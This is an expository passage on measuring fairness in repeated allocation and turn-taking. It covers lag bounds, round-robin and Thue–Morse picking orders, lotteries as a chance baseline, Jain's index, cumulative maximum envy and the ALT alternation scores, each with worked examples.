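With shares of 3:2:1, this method produces the order ABACBA. In round 1, a win would put C 0.83 turns ahead, which is over the limit of 0.75, so C has to wait. Without a win, A would fall behind by the limit after 0.75 ÷ 1/2 = 1.5 rounds and B after 2.25, so A wins. In round 4, another win would put A a full turn ahead, so A has to wait. B could wait 2.25 more rounds before reaching the limit but C only 1.5, so C wins.

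A simpler rule gives each turn to the agent with the largest lag. Huang and Tian (2026), in *Primitive periods in greedy chip-firing games*, prove that, when the shares are fractions, this rule always settles into the shortest cycle that can match those shares. For shares in the ratio 3:2:1, the cycle has six rounds, of which the agents win three, two and one. The rule also fully makes up earlier shortfalls if they are whole numbers of turns. For example, if A and B have equal shares and A won the first two rounds, B wins the next two and they then alternate.

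However, the simpler rule can exceed Tijdeman's limit. All lags are zero at the start, so the first turn depends on how the allocator breaks ties. If C wins the tie in the 3:2:1 example, it is 0.83 ahead after one round. A variant that Huang and Tian call *add-then-select* avoids this by adding each agent's share of the coming round to its lag before comparing the lags. It also produces ABACBA if A wins ties.

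Add-then-select is the best possible rule when shares change and the allocator does not know what they will be. It keeps every lag within 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and no rule without knowledge of future shares can guarantee less. The price of not knowing grows with the number of agents:

| Agents | Limit if all shares are known in advance | Limit if future shares are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
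| 3 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.93 |

Liu and Reis extend the known-shares limit to rounds of unequal weight, showing that everyone's lag can stay within L times the weight of the heaviest round. For example, if three nurses share a known list of shifts of up to 12 hours, the allocator can keep each nurse within 9 hours of their share at all times. In the carpooling problem, where only some agents are available in each round, the unavoidable lag can come arbitrarily close to 1 even with three agents.

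These limits apply only to prefixes, the runs of rounds that start at round 1. If the laboratories repeat the cycle ABACBA, A is 0.5 behind after round 5 and 0.5 ahead after round 7, because it wins both rounds 6 and 7 when its share of them is one. Liu and Reis disproved a conjecture that an allocator could always keep the deviation within 1 over every run of consecutive rounds, including prefixes.

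Computer scientists use the same reference to schedule tasks. In *proportionate-progress* scheduling, each task needs a fixed fraction of a processor's time, and the scheduler tries to keep the time each task has received within one slot of its share of the time elapsed so far. Baruah, Gehrke and colleagues point out in *Fair on-line scheduling of a dynamic set of tasks on a single resource* that Tijdeman's work gives a simple and efficient way to do this, and they also consider tasks that arrive and leave partway through. *Webster Sequences, Apportionment Problems, and Just-In-Time Sequencing* (2020) connects the problem to dividing seats in a legislature and to ordering jobs on a production line.

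### Round-robin and perfect alternation

Histories with the same largest lag can differ in how regularly each agent wins. The largest lag is 0.5 in both ABABABAB and ABBAABBA, but an agent always waits one round between wins in the first history and either zero or two rounds in the second. If regular access matters, a stricter reference is round-robin, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order that repeats.

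Papadopoulos and colleagues define *perfect alternation* as each of the n agents winning alone exactly once in every run of n consecutive rounds. This forces the agents to win in a fixed order, although the definition does not mention one.

To see why, compare the window of n rounds starting in round t with the window starting one round later. They share rounds t + 1 to t + n − 1, which have n − 1 different winners because nobody wins twice in the same window. The one remaining agent must win round t to have a win in the earlier window, and round t + n to have a win in the later one. This is true for every t, so the whole history repeats every n rounds.

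Conversely, if the first n rounds contain each agent once and the pattern then repeats, every window of n rounds contains each agent once. The first n rounds therefore determine the whole of a perfectly alternating history, and the agents can win those rounds in any order. There are n choices for the first winner, n − 1 for the second and so on, which makes n! orders in total (2 for two agents, 6 for three and 120 for five). Some of these are the same cycle with a different starting point, such as ABC, BCA and CAB.

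Perfect alternation is much rarer than equal totals. Of the 70 eight-round histories in which A and B win four rounds each, 16 give both agents one win in each successive pair of rounds. Only two of those, ABABABAB and BABABABA, alternate perfectly. Perfect alternation also requires each of the n agents to wait exactly n − 1 rounds between wins. The ALT and RP scores for turn-taking are both highest under perfect alternation.

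The definition treats all n! orders as equally good, but the agents may prefer some orders to others. If five agents take turns and the sequence stops after 12 rounds, the first two in the order have three wins each and the others have two each. Drawing lots for the order is a simple way to give every agent the same chance of an extra win.

Perfect alternation is also easy to break. One round without a sole winner makes n windows fail, even if the agents resume their order immediately. This reference is suitable only when all agents have equal claims. With shares of 3:2:1, a fixed rotation of the three laboratories would give C a third of the rounds, although it is entitled to only a sixth.

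### When strict alternation is not the fairest order

Round-robin makes sense as a reference when all turns are worth the same. Earlier turns are worth more when nights on a telescope get worse as the season ends, or when agents take turns choosing from a set of different items. Whoever goes first then gains a little in every cycle.

In a *picking sequence*, agents take turns in an order set in advance, each taking the item it likes best from those that remain. *Efficiency and Sequenceability in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Additive Preferences* (2016) calls these sequences of sincere choices, because the definition assumes that nobody picks strategically. Suppose A and B choose from eight items that they both value at 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. With strict alternation, A gets 8, 6, 4 and 2, for a total of 20, and B gets 7, 5, 3 and 1, for a total of 16. In each of the four rounds,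 B's item is worth 1 less than A's.

Reversing the order in every second pair gives ABBAABBA. A then gets 8, 5, 4 and 1, and B gets 7, 6, 3 and 2, so both have 18. With more than two agents, the order is 1, 2, …, n, then n, …, 2, 1, and so on. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2025), in *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences*, call this *balanced alternation* and note that Harvard Business School uses it to allocate courses. Other writers use the name for different sequences, including the one below.

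The *Thue–Morse order* takes the idea of reversal further. It begins with A, and each step adds a copy of everything so far with A and B swapped. A becomes AB, then ABBA, then ABBABAAB. *How to make the most of a shared meal* (2011) gives two equivalent definitions. The first repeatedly replaces every A with AB and every B with BA. The second numbers the turns from zero and gives a turn to A if its number has an even number of ones in binary, and to B otherwise. *Thue, Combinatorics on words, and conjectures inspired by the Thue-Morse sequence* (2014) describes the order as the result of repeated attempts to improve on the fairness of ABAB.

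With values from 8 down to 1, the Thue–Morse order also gives both agents 18, so this example does not show any advantage over ABBAABBA. The two orders come apart when the values do not fall in equal steps:

| Order | Values 8, 7, …, 1 | Values 64, 49, 36, …, 1 | Values 128, 64, 32, …, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 20 and 16 | 120 and 84 | 170 and 85 |
| ABBAABBA | 18 and 18 | 106 and 98 | 153 and 102 |
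| ABBABAAB | 18 and 18 | 102 and 102 | 150 and 105 |

In the middle column the values are squares, so the steps between them shrink. Reversing every second pair leaves A ahead by 8, while the Thue–Morse order still gives equal totals. In the last column each value is half the one before. A's first item is worth 128 and the other seven are worth 127 together, so A is ahead even if B takes everything else.

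The Thue–Morse order also arises from a duel between two equally inaccurate players. *Greedy Galois Games* (Cooper and Dutle, 2011) considers players who agree beforehand that each shot will go to whoever is less likely to have won by that point. Alice shoots first, and Bob then gets two shots because one is not enough to catch up. As the chance of a hit approaches zero, the order of shots approaches the Thue–Morse order. The order differs when the players are more accurate. For example, if each shot has a one-in-three chance of hitting, the first eight turns are ABBABABB, which departs from Thue–Morse at the seventh turn.

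The order also depends on a correct start. *Fair Duels after a False Start* (2026) considers duels in which the first few shots do not follow the agreed rule but all later shots do. The order eventually becomes periodic, unlike the Thue–Morse order, unless the only mistake was the choice of who shot first. An allocator who takes over an uneven history should therefore choose the next turn from the actual totals instead of continuing a standard sequence.

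So far A and B have valued the items identically. Celine and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, round-robin is never better for the worst-off agent than any other order in which everyone picks once per cycle, given the same first cycle. The result can fail when values differ, even if the agents rank the items in the same order. Suppose A values four items at 6, 4, 3 and 2, and B values them at 8, 7, 3 and 2. Under ABAB both agents get 9. Under ABBA, A gets 8 and B gets 10, so reversing the second cycle leaves the worse-off agent with less.

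All these orders give the same basic guarantee, EF1. Celine and colleagues show that a picking sequence always produces an EF1 allocation exactly when no two agents' numbers of turns ever differ by more than one. A gap of two turns can break EF1 because the items picked by then might all be equally valuable and the remaining items worthless.

An order that looks lopsided can have a stronger guarantee. An agent's *maximin share* is the most it could be sure of getting if it divided the items into n bundles and received the worst one. Celine and colleagues compare the fraction of this share that each order guarantees. One of the best orders lets the agent who picks last in the first cycle pick first in every later cycle. For two agents and eight items, this order is ABBABABA, which gives A 17 and B 19 when the values fall from 8 to 1. Round-robin has the worst guarantee, and balanced alternation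 is equally bad once there are at least 3n − 1 items. The guarantee is for the worst case over all possible values, so an order with a strong guarantee can still produce unequal totals in a particular case.

Another difficulty arises when the items do not divide evenly. In *Who Picks First?*, Chernulich and Yenmez (2026) give the example of three fans, Alice, Bob and Carol, who share tickets to seven games and rank the games identically. Round-robin gives Alice both the first pick and the extra ticket. Chernulich and Yenmez propose that the fans with fewer tickets should pick earlier in every cycle and reverse their order from one cycle to the next. If Carol gets the extra ticket, the order is Alice, Bob, Carol; Bob, Alice, Carol; Carol.

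If the games are worth 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 1, round-robin gives Alice 12, Bob 9 and Carol 7. The proposed order gives Alice and Bob 10 each and Carol 8, so picking earlier more than makes up for having one ticket fewer than Carol. Plain reversal, with the extra ticket going to Alice, gives 10, 9 and 9, the most even split of the three. Chernulich and Yenmez still prefer their order because it doesn't depend on particular values. However large the gaps between games, a fan with two tickets would not envy Carol's three if any one of them were removed.

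### A lottery as the reference

An allocator can also draw a winner at random in every round. Everyone then has the same chance each time, and nobody needs to keep a record. But each draw is independent of earlier ones, so an agent that has been unlucky is no more likely to win the next round.

If an agent wins each round with probability p, its number of wins after T rounds has an average of Tp and a standard deviation of

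√(T·p·(1 − p)).

When each round is allocated at random between two agents with equal chances, the standard deviation of each agent's wins after T rounds is √T/2. After 100 rounds, each agent has 50 wins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. After 10,000 rounds, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. The standard deviation falls from 5% to 0.5% of all rounds, so each agent's share of wins converges on one half, but the typical lag behind an equal split grows from 5 wins to 50. Under strict alternation, the lag never exceeds 0.5 wins.

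Nearly equal shares therefore don't show that a lottery has evened things out. In a typical result after 100 rounds, one agent has about 54 wins and the other 46. After 10,000 rounds, the split is about 5,040 to 4,960. The ratio of the lower count to the higher has risen from 0.85 to 0.98, but the unlucky agent is now 80 wins behind instead of 8.

Long waits are also common. With five agents, a given agent has a 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, chance of winning none of the next 20 rounds, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the five is about 5.7%. Over 1,000 rounds, each agent wins about 200 times, and roughly two of those wins are followed by a wait of 20 rounds or more. With round-robin, no agent waits more than four rounds.

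A compromise is to shuffle the agents at the start of each cycle and let everyone win once before the next shuffle. The order stays hard to predict, but no lag reaches 1. With five agents, an agent waits at most eight rounds between wins, which happens when it comes first in one cycle and last in the next.

A lottery is a useful reference even for allocators who would never use one, because it shows how a measure scores random behaviour. That score is the measure's *chance baseline*, and a history has to beat it before its own score is evidence of turn-taking. Two agents who ignore each other's past wins can easily reach a ratio of 0.98 if the history is long enough. But the probability that a lottery gives each of five agents exactly one win in five rounds is 5!/5⁵, or about 3.8%, so this result is hard to explain by luck if it happens regularly. The baseline also has to match the setting,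 because agents who act at random in the Honey-Jar Game sometimes collide, whereas a lottery always produces one winner.

### Matching the reference to the case

For agents with unequal claims, such as the laboratories that paid 3:2:1, lag is the natural reference. It also works when claims change from day to day, as in the car pool, or when shifts differ in length, as long as the record includes each agent's share of every round. Lag is measured in wins, so it gives the number of turns an agent is owed.

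Round-robin is a suitable reference when agents have equal claims, compete for the same thing each time and are harmed by irregular waits, like drivers at a single-lane bridge. It is too strict if they only need equal totals every week or so, because it would rule out ABBAABBA for no practical reason. If early turns are more valuable, as in a course draft, ABBAABBA or the Thue–Morse order is a better reference. Which of those is fairer depends on how quickly the values fall and whether the agents agree about them.

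A lottery is the reference to use when nobody assigned the turns and the question is whether the agents coordinated at all. It can also be a reasonable way to allocate something once or twice among people who may never meet again, because there are no later rounds in which to compensate the losers.

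## Measuring shares and envy through time

Many studies of repeated games score a history by adding up what each agent received and measuring how uneven the totals are. Such measures are quick to compute, but they ignore the order of the rounds. We can recover some information about the order by applying a measure after every round, or within short stretches of the history, instead of only at the end.

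### Measures of final totals

Let Rᵢ be the total that agent i has received after T rounds, in wins or in value. *Efficiency* compares the sum of these totals with the most the agents could have earned:

efficiency = ΣRᵢ / (T · r),

where r is the reward for a sole win. In the six-round Honey-Jar history from the previous section, five rounds have a sole winner and two agents tie in the other. If a sole win pays 100 and each tied agent gets a third of that, the agents earn 567 out of a possible 600, so efficiency is 0.94. An agent that wins every round alone produces an efficiency of 1, so we also need a measure of equality. Four are common:

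- lowest total ÷ highest total
- mean total ÷ highest total
- Jain's index, (ΣRᵢ)² / (n · ΣRᵢ²)
- the Gini coefficient, Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n · ΣRᵢ)

When all totals are equal, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the other three measures are 1. To make higher values mean greater equality, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) uses 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The table applies the measures to twelve wins shared among four agents:

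| Wins | Lowest ÷ highest | Mean ÷ highest | Jain's index | 1 − Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 3, 3, 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 12, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems*, object that the ratio of the lowest total to the highest ignores every agent in between. The second and third rows of the table show the problem, and dividing the mean by the highest total does not solve it. Jain's index and the Gini coefficient both use every agent's total, so they can give the two rows different values.

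If k of n agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, Jain's index is k/n, so a score of 0.75 can mean that three out of four agents were served. The mean-to-highest ratio and 1 minus the Gini coefficient also equal k/n in this case, as the last two rows show.

The index stays high under moderate inequality. Jain and colleagues prove that if nobody receives more than K times as much as anyone else, the index cannot fall below 4K/(K + 1)². For K = 2 this limit is 0.89, which is the score when one of three agents wins twice and the other two win once each.

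When agents have unequal claims, Jain and colleagues divide each agent's total by its entitlement before computing the index. For the three laboratories that paid 3:2:1, win counts of 3, 2 and 1 then give an index of 1, while the raw counts would give 0.86.

### Conflicting definitions and empty totals

Two 2026 papers with overlapping authors define *reward fairness* differently. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos and colleagues divide the lowest cumulative reward by the highest, counting only agents with a positive reward. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papadopoulos and colleagues divide the mean reward of all agents by the highest. If two agents earn 60 and 100, reward fairness is 0.6 by the first definition and 0.8 by the second.

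Both papers nevertheless report a reward fairness of 0.921 and the same alternation score for three learning agents under the same settings. The two formulas cannot both give 0.921 for the same rewards, because if the lowest reward is 0.921 times the highest, the mean must be between 0.947 and 0.974 times the highest. Unless the two papers used different runs, at least one of the figures does not match its stated definition. Anyone comparing results across the papers should recompute the measure from the agents' rewards.

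The first definition leaves out agents with nothing, so it can hide exclusion, like the win ratios discussed earlier. If one of four agents wins all twelve rounds, its total is both the lowest and the highest counted, so the lowest-to-highest ratio is 1. Dividing the mean total of all four agents by the highest total gives 0.25.

A different problem arises when nobody earns anything, as when all the agents in the Honey-Jar Game collide in every round. Each of the four equality measures is then 0/0. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant to the average in the Gini coefficient's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The numerator is still 0, so the Gini coefficient is 0, the same as for perfect equality. Reporting efficiency as well makes the failure obvious, because efficiency is also 0.

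High scores can also arise by chance. When Papadopoulos and colleagues had groups of two to ten agents act at random for 10,000 rounds, the ratio of the fewest sole wins to the most was between 0.82 and 0.97.

### Why totals cannot show the order

All these measures share a limitation that follows from simple arithmetic. Let rᵢ(t) be what agent i receives in round t, so that

Rᵢ = rᵢ(1) + rᵢ(2) + … + rᵢ(T).

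Now put the rounds in a different order, so that round π(t) takes the place of round t, where π is any permutation of the numbers 1 to T. Agent i's total becomes

rᵢ(π(1)) + rᵢ(π(2)) + … + rᵢ(π(T)),

which has the same terms in a different order and so the same sum. This is true of every agent. No function of the final totals can therefore change when the rounds are reordered.

If two agents win 50 rounds each out of 100, there are about 10²⁹ possible orders, and they all get the same score. Reporting several such measures together does not help, because they all depend only on the totals. Papadopoulos and colleagues paired efficiency with three different fairness ratios and went through the combinations of low, intermediate and high values. As the proof implies, no combination revealed the order of the wins.

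*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) uses Jain's index and the Gini coefficient to check that a shared signal does not lead to some agents being exploited. By both measures, the final allocations are fair with or without the signal. The measures would give the same result whether the agents took turns or held the resource in long blocks.

The proof moves each round together with its rewards. If the value of a turn depends on when it comes, swapping only the winners of two rounds can change the totals, as with the two laboratories that preferred different weeks. Totals that discount old rounds also change with the order, because a round's weight depends on its position in the history.

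A measure can also use the timing of rewards and still miss the difference between orders. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* defines *sustainability* as the average time at which agents collect rewards, calculated for each agent and then averaged over agents. In our three eight-round histories, the average rounds in which A and B win are:

- 4 and 5 in ABABABAB
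- 4.5 and 4.5 in ABBAABBA
- 2.5 and 6.5 in AAAABBBB

The average over the two agents is 4.5 in every case, so only the separate figures show that B wins much later than A in AAAABBBB.

### Following the gap after every round

Applying Jain's index to every prefix does reveal the unfairness of AAAABBBB. The index is 0.5 for the first four rounds, when A gets every turn, and then rises through 0.74, 0.90 and 0.98 to 1. Its average over the eight prefixes is 0.70, compared with 0.92 for each of the other two histories.

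However, the index gives the same gap less weight as totals grow. A lead of one win scores 0.5 after round 1 but 0.98 after round 7. If missing a turn is as bad late in the history as early on, the difference in wins is a better measure.

Lag and envy can both be measured after each round. An agent's *lag* is the number of wins by which it is behind its share. If an agent values every win at 1, it envies an agent with more wins by the difference between their win counts. With two such agents and equal shares, the envy after each round is twice the lag of whoever is behind.

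| History | Envy after rounds 1 to 8 | Sum of envy | Largest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| ABBAABBA | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| AAAABBBB | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 16 | 2 |

By both measures, AAAABBBB is four times as bad as the other histories. If a fair coin decided every round, the sum of envy would average 13.1, so AAAABBBB also does worse than the coin does on average, even though it gives A and B equal totals.

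The largest lag reflects only the worst moment, while the sum also reflects how long envy lasts. The largest lag is 1 in both AABBABAB and AABBAABB, but the sums are 6 and 8 because B falls two wins behind once in the first history and twice in the second.

Neither measure separates ABABABAB from ABBAABBA. In both histories, the agents are level after every even round and one win apart after every odd round. They differ in who is behind, which the size of the gap does not show. Adding up each agent's envy separately would favour ABBAABBA, as the per-agent sums of Alamdari and colleagues did, although its turns are less regular. Measuring regularity requires looking at waiting times or at who wins within short windows.

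### Cumulative maximum envy

Goldberg and colleagues define the sum of envy for any number of agents and for items of different values. One item arrives per round, the allocator knows the whole sequence in advance, and nobody can move an item once it has been allocated. If Aᵢ(t) is agent i's bundle after t items, i's envy of j at that point is

eᵢⱼ(t) = max{0, vᵢ(Aⱼ(t)) − vᵢ(Aᵢ(t))}.

Let c(t) be the largest of these values over all pairs of agents. *Cumulative maximum envy* over m items is then

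c(1) + c(2) + … + c(m).

This sum is the area under the curve of the worst envy over time, so it increases with both the size and the duration of envy. Some papers on online allocation use "cumulative envy" to mean c(t) itself, not the sum.

The pair with the largest envy can change from round to round. An agent's total envy over all rounds cannot exceed cumulative maximum envy, but one agent's total may be much larger than another's. Goldberg and colleagues suggest minimising the largest of these totals in future work. They also suggest giving recent envy more weight than old envy.

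When all agents value the items identically, there is a limit to how low the measure can go. Let L(t) and U(t) be the values of the smallest and largest bundles after t items. Whoever receives item t had at least L(t − 1) before and has at most U(t) afterwards. The item's value is therefore at most

U(t) − L(t − 1) = c(t) + L(t) − L(t − 1).

Summing this over all m items shows that their total value V is at most cumulative maximum envy plus L(m). Since L(m), the value of the smallest final bundle, is at most V/n, cumulative maximum envy is at least (1 − 1/n)V. For eight wins shared between two agents, this lower bound is 4, so no order can have less cumulative maximum envy than ABABABAB or ABBAABBA. When all items are worth the same, round-robin reaches the lower bound at the end of every full cycle.

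### The cost of looking only at the end

Minimising envy at the end can make it much worse earlier. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues, two agents value each of m items identically, where m is odd and at least 5. The first m − 1 items are equal in value and worth 99 in total, and the last is worth 100. Giving one agent the first m − 1 items and the other the last item reduces the final envy to 1, but envy reaches 99 just before the last item is allocated.

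To minimise final envy, the allocator gives all the small items to one agent and the large one to the other. They finish with 99 and 100, so final envy is 1. But the second agent has nothing until the last round, and cumulative maximum envy is 99m/2 + 1. If the allocator instead alternates the small items between the agents, cumulative maximum envy is 149.5 for any such m. With 101 items, the first method gives 5,000.5, more than 33 times as much. However, alternating raises final envy from 1 to 100, because the agents have equal totals when one of them receives the large item.

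Alternation may not be fairer here, because the measure stops counting at the last item, while the agents may have to live with the result for much longer. Suppose k more rounds pass in which nothing of value arrives. With 101 items, cumulative maximum envy becomes 5,000.5 + k for the first method and 149.5 + 100k for alternation. The two are equal when k = 49, and after that alternation is worse. The ranking therefore depends on how long the final allocation lasts, which the allocator has to decide before computing the measure.

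The order in which items arrive also affects cumulative maximum envy. If the large item comes first, even the best allocation has a score of 101m/2, or 5,100.5 for 101 items, because the agent without the large item needs all the small ones just to come within 1 of the other. A high score can therefore result from an unlucky sequence rather than a poor allocation, so it is best to compare it with the lowest score possible for the same sequence.

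### How hard it is to minimise

Finding that lowest score is difficult in general. Goldberg and colleagues prove that deciding whether cumulative maximum envy can stay within a given limit is NP-complete, even if all agents value the items identically or if each agent values every item at either 0 or 1. In both cases, no efficient method can guarantee a result within any constant multiple of the best possible unless P = NP, meaning that every NP-complete problem has an efficient solution.

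The proof for identical values uses the known hard problem of deciding whether 3k numbers can be split into k groups of three with equal sums. It turns the numbers into items for k + 2 agents, who can all hold equal value at a particular moment only if such a split exists. A long run of worthless items follows, so any envy left at that moment counts again in every remaining round, and even a small gap eventually produces a very large score.

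Some cases are easier. When the same item returns every round and everyone values it equally, giving it to whoever has won least minimises envy after every round. For a fixed number of agents, a method that tracks all possible bundle values finds the best allocation in time polynomial in the number of items and their largest value. But the exponent grows with the square of the number of agents, so the method is practical only for very small groups. If a fixed number of agents have identical whole-number values, an allocator can get arbitrarily close to the best score by rounding the values first, though getting closer takes more computing time.

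Sometimes the allocator can also choose the order of the items, as when a food bank has several donated pallets in storage. The problem is still NP-complete for two agents with identical values, but a simple rule then comes close to the lowest possible score. The allocator hands out the items from least to most valuable, giving each to whoever has the least so far. The resulting score is at most 1.5 times the minimum with two agents and at most n/(n − 1) times the minimum with n agents, or about 1.11 times for ten agents. It also never exceeds the minimum by more than (1 − 1/n) times the value of the most valuable item.

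Items worth 1, 1 and 2 show that the factor of 1.5 is exact for two agents. The rule produces envy of 1, 0 and 2 after each item in turn, a total of 3. Handing the items out in the order 1, 2, 1 produces envy of 1, 1 and 0, a total of 2.

This rule leaves the most valuable items in storage until the end. Cumulative maximum envy does not account for this delay, because nobody can envy an item that no one has received. If the items are food, the delay may matter more than the envy.

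### Jain's index in sliding windows

Network researchers have long dealt with systems that are fair on average but unfair over short periods. Koksal, Kassab and Balakrishnan, in *An Analysis of Short-Term Fairness in Wireless Media Access Protocols* (2000), studied stations that compete to send packets over the same wireless channel. They slid a window of w transmissions along the record one step at a time, computed Jain's index in each window and averaged the results. Repeating this for different values of w shows how fairness depends on window length.

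They compare strict alternation with a repeating pattern of four turns for A and four for B. The second pattern is unfair in some windows of four, but every window of eight contains four turns for each. Applied to our three histories, the method gives these averages:

| Window | ABABABAB | ABBAABBA | AAAABBBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 1 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 3 rounds | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 4 rounds | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
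| 6 rounds | 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 8 rounds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Windows of two rounds distinguish all three histories, including the two with the same cumulative maximum envy. Windows of four rounds distinguish only AAAABBBB from the other two, and a window of eight gives the final total.

Strict alternation between two agents has an index of only 0.9 in windows of three, because three turns cannot be split evenly, although Koksal and colleagues describe it as perfectly fair over any period. A longer window does not always give a higher score. ABBAABBA scores 1 in windows of four and 0.97 in windows of six. With n agents, window lengths that are multiples of n make sense because they make an even split possible.

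For real traffic, Koksal and colleagues treated an average index of 0.95 as fair. On a commercial wireless system called WaveLAN, two stations needed windows of about 950 transmissions to reach this level, three needed about 250, and four needed about 450. The system's method of avoiding collisions only partly explains why the windows had to be so long. Each time a waiting station found the channel busy again, it doubled the range from which it drew its next random delay, up to a limit. The station that had just transmitted was therefore increasingly likely to keep the channel. But in the paper's model of this method, a station keeps the channel for only three or four packets on average, while in the two-station recordings it sent about 109 in a row. Koksal and colleagues attribute the difference to faults in the implementation and other bottlenecks in the system they measured.

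If a fair coin decides who transmits next, the average index reaches 0.95 in windows of only 18 transmissions. Successful transmissions follow the same pattern in the paper's model of two stations using *slotted ALOHA*, a simpler system in which stations wait a random time after a collision. The WaveLAN stations needed windows of 950 transmissions, about fifty times as long. But in the paper's models, the probability of a collision was at least 33% with ALOHA and at most 4% with the WaveLAN method. The fairness index does not reflect this difference because it counts only successful transmissions, so Koksal and colleagues recommend reporting collisions separately.

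An average of 0.95 can still hide serious unfairness. Two agents get that average if they split nine windows out of ten evenly and one agent wins everything in the other. A constant 60 to 40 split scores 0.96 in every window, but after 1,000 rounds it leaves the disadvantaged agent 100 wins behind its equal share. Reporting the lowest-scoring window would reveal the occasional monopoly, and reporting the largest lag would reveal the constant bias.

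## Measuring turn order and waiting

Jain's index, computed in sliding windows, shows how evenly agents share each stretch of a history, but it was not designed for turn-taking. Two other families of scores were designed for that purpose. The *ALT* (alternation) scores are based on who wins within each run of n rounds, where n is the number of agents. *Rotational Periodicity*, or RP, is based on how long each agent waits and how often it wins. RP was proposed as a fast substitute for ALT, but the two can disagree sharply. For example, the history AAAABBBB scores 0.36 on the main ALT measure and a perfect 1 on RP.

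### The ALT scores

*Alternation Measures for the Evaluation of Selfish Agents' Turn-Taking* (Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla, 2021) introduced six ALT scores. Later work mainly uses three of them, CALT, EALT and AALT (complete, exclusive and absolute alternation). All three compare a history to perfect alternation, in which every agent wins alone exactly once in every n consecutive rounds.

To compute them, we slide a window of n rounds along the history, one round at a time. A history of T rounds has T − n + 1 such windows. Each window gets a value, and the score is the average over all windows. The values depend on these counts:

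- f, the number of different agents that reach the resource at least once, alone or in a tie
- a, the total number of arrivals, with each tied agent counted separately
- w, the number of rounds with a sole winner
- g, the number of agents with exactly one sole win
- y, the number of arrivals in a particular round

The value of a window is then

CALT = (f/a)² · Σ(n − y) / (n(n − 1)), where the sum covers the rounds in the window,

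EALT = w·f / n²,

AALT = g / a.

CALT's first factor falls when the same agents keep arriving. Its second factor falls when agents collide, because a round with one arrival adds n − 1 to the sum, while a collision of all n agents adds nothing. EALT multiplies the share of rounds that have a sole winner by the share of agents that arrive at all. AALT is the strictest because an agent that wins twice in a window or only ties adds nothing to the score.

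The six-round Honey-Jar history A, B, C, {A,B}, C, A, where {A,B} is a tie, has four windows:

| Window | f | a | w | g | CALT | EALT | AALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, {A,B} | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.469 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| C, {A,B}, C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.667 | 0 |
| {A,B}, C, A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.469 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Average | | | | | 0.602 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

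In the window B, C, {A,B}, three agents make four arrivals, so CALT's first factor is (3/4)² = 0.5625. The rounds add 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 5 out of a possible 6, so CALT is 0.5625 × 5/6 ≈ 0.469. In the window C, {A,B}, C, AALT is 0 because C wins twice and A and B only tie.

With two agents and no ties, there are only two kinds of window. If the winner changes, all three scores are 1. If the same agent wins twice, CALT is 0.25, EALT is 0.5 and AALT is 0. The three eight-round histories each have seven windows:

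| History | Windows with a change of winner | CALT | EALT | AALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ABBAABBA | 4 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| AAAABBBB | 1 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Unlike cumulative maximum envy, the ALT scores therefore separate ABABABAB from ABBAABBA.

### What an ALT score can hide

A CALT of 0.602 is hard to interpret by itself, so Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla compare such scores with a case in which x of the n agents rotate perfectly and the others never arrive. Every window then has n sole wins by x different agents, so CALT is (x/n)² and EALT is x/n. The *AltRatio* is the fraction x/n that would produce the observed score. For CALT, it is the square root of the score. The six-round history has an AltRatio of √0.602 = 0.78, so by this measure its three agents coordinate as well as 2.3 perfectly rotating agents out of three.

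The formula in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* does not support reading AALT as an AltRatio without conversion, although Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that this is mostly possible. If four of five agents rotate, each window of five rounds contains one agent that wins twice and three that win once. AALT is then 0.6, although the AltRatio is 0.8. If half the agents or fewer rotate, AALT is 0.

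Papadopoulos and colleagues also write that every ALT score is 0 when coordination fails completely. This is true if all agents collide in every round, but not if one agent wins every round. In that case, x = 1, so CALT is 1/n² and EALT is 1/n. A permanent monopoly in a group of two therefore has a CALT of 0.25, the same as five rotating agents in a group of ten.

CALT and EALT also mix collisions with turn order. Suppose A wins two rounds alone, B and C then tie, and this pattern repeats. B and C never win alone, but CALT is 0.47 and EALT is 0.67, because both scores count B and C among the agents that arrive. If A and B instead alternate perfectly and C never arrives, CALT is only 0.44, although two agents get regular turns rather than one. AALT separates the two histories better, with 0 for the first and 0.33 for the second. EALT also distinguishes them if f counts only sole winners, which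 lowers it to 0.22 for the first history and leaves it at 0.67 for the second.

This change is an improvement only if tied agents block each other. In that case, reporting the share of rounds with a sole winner separately is even clearer.

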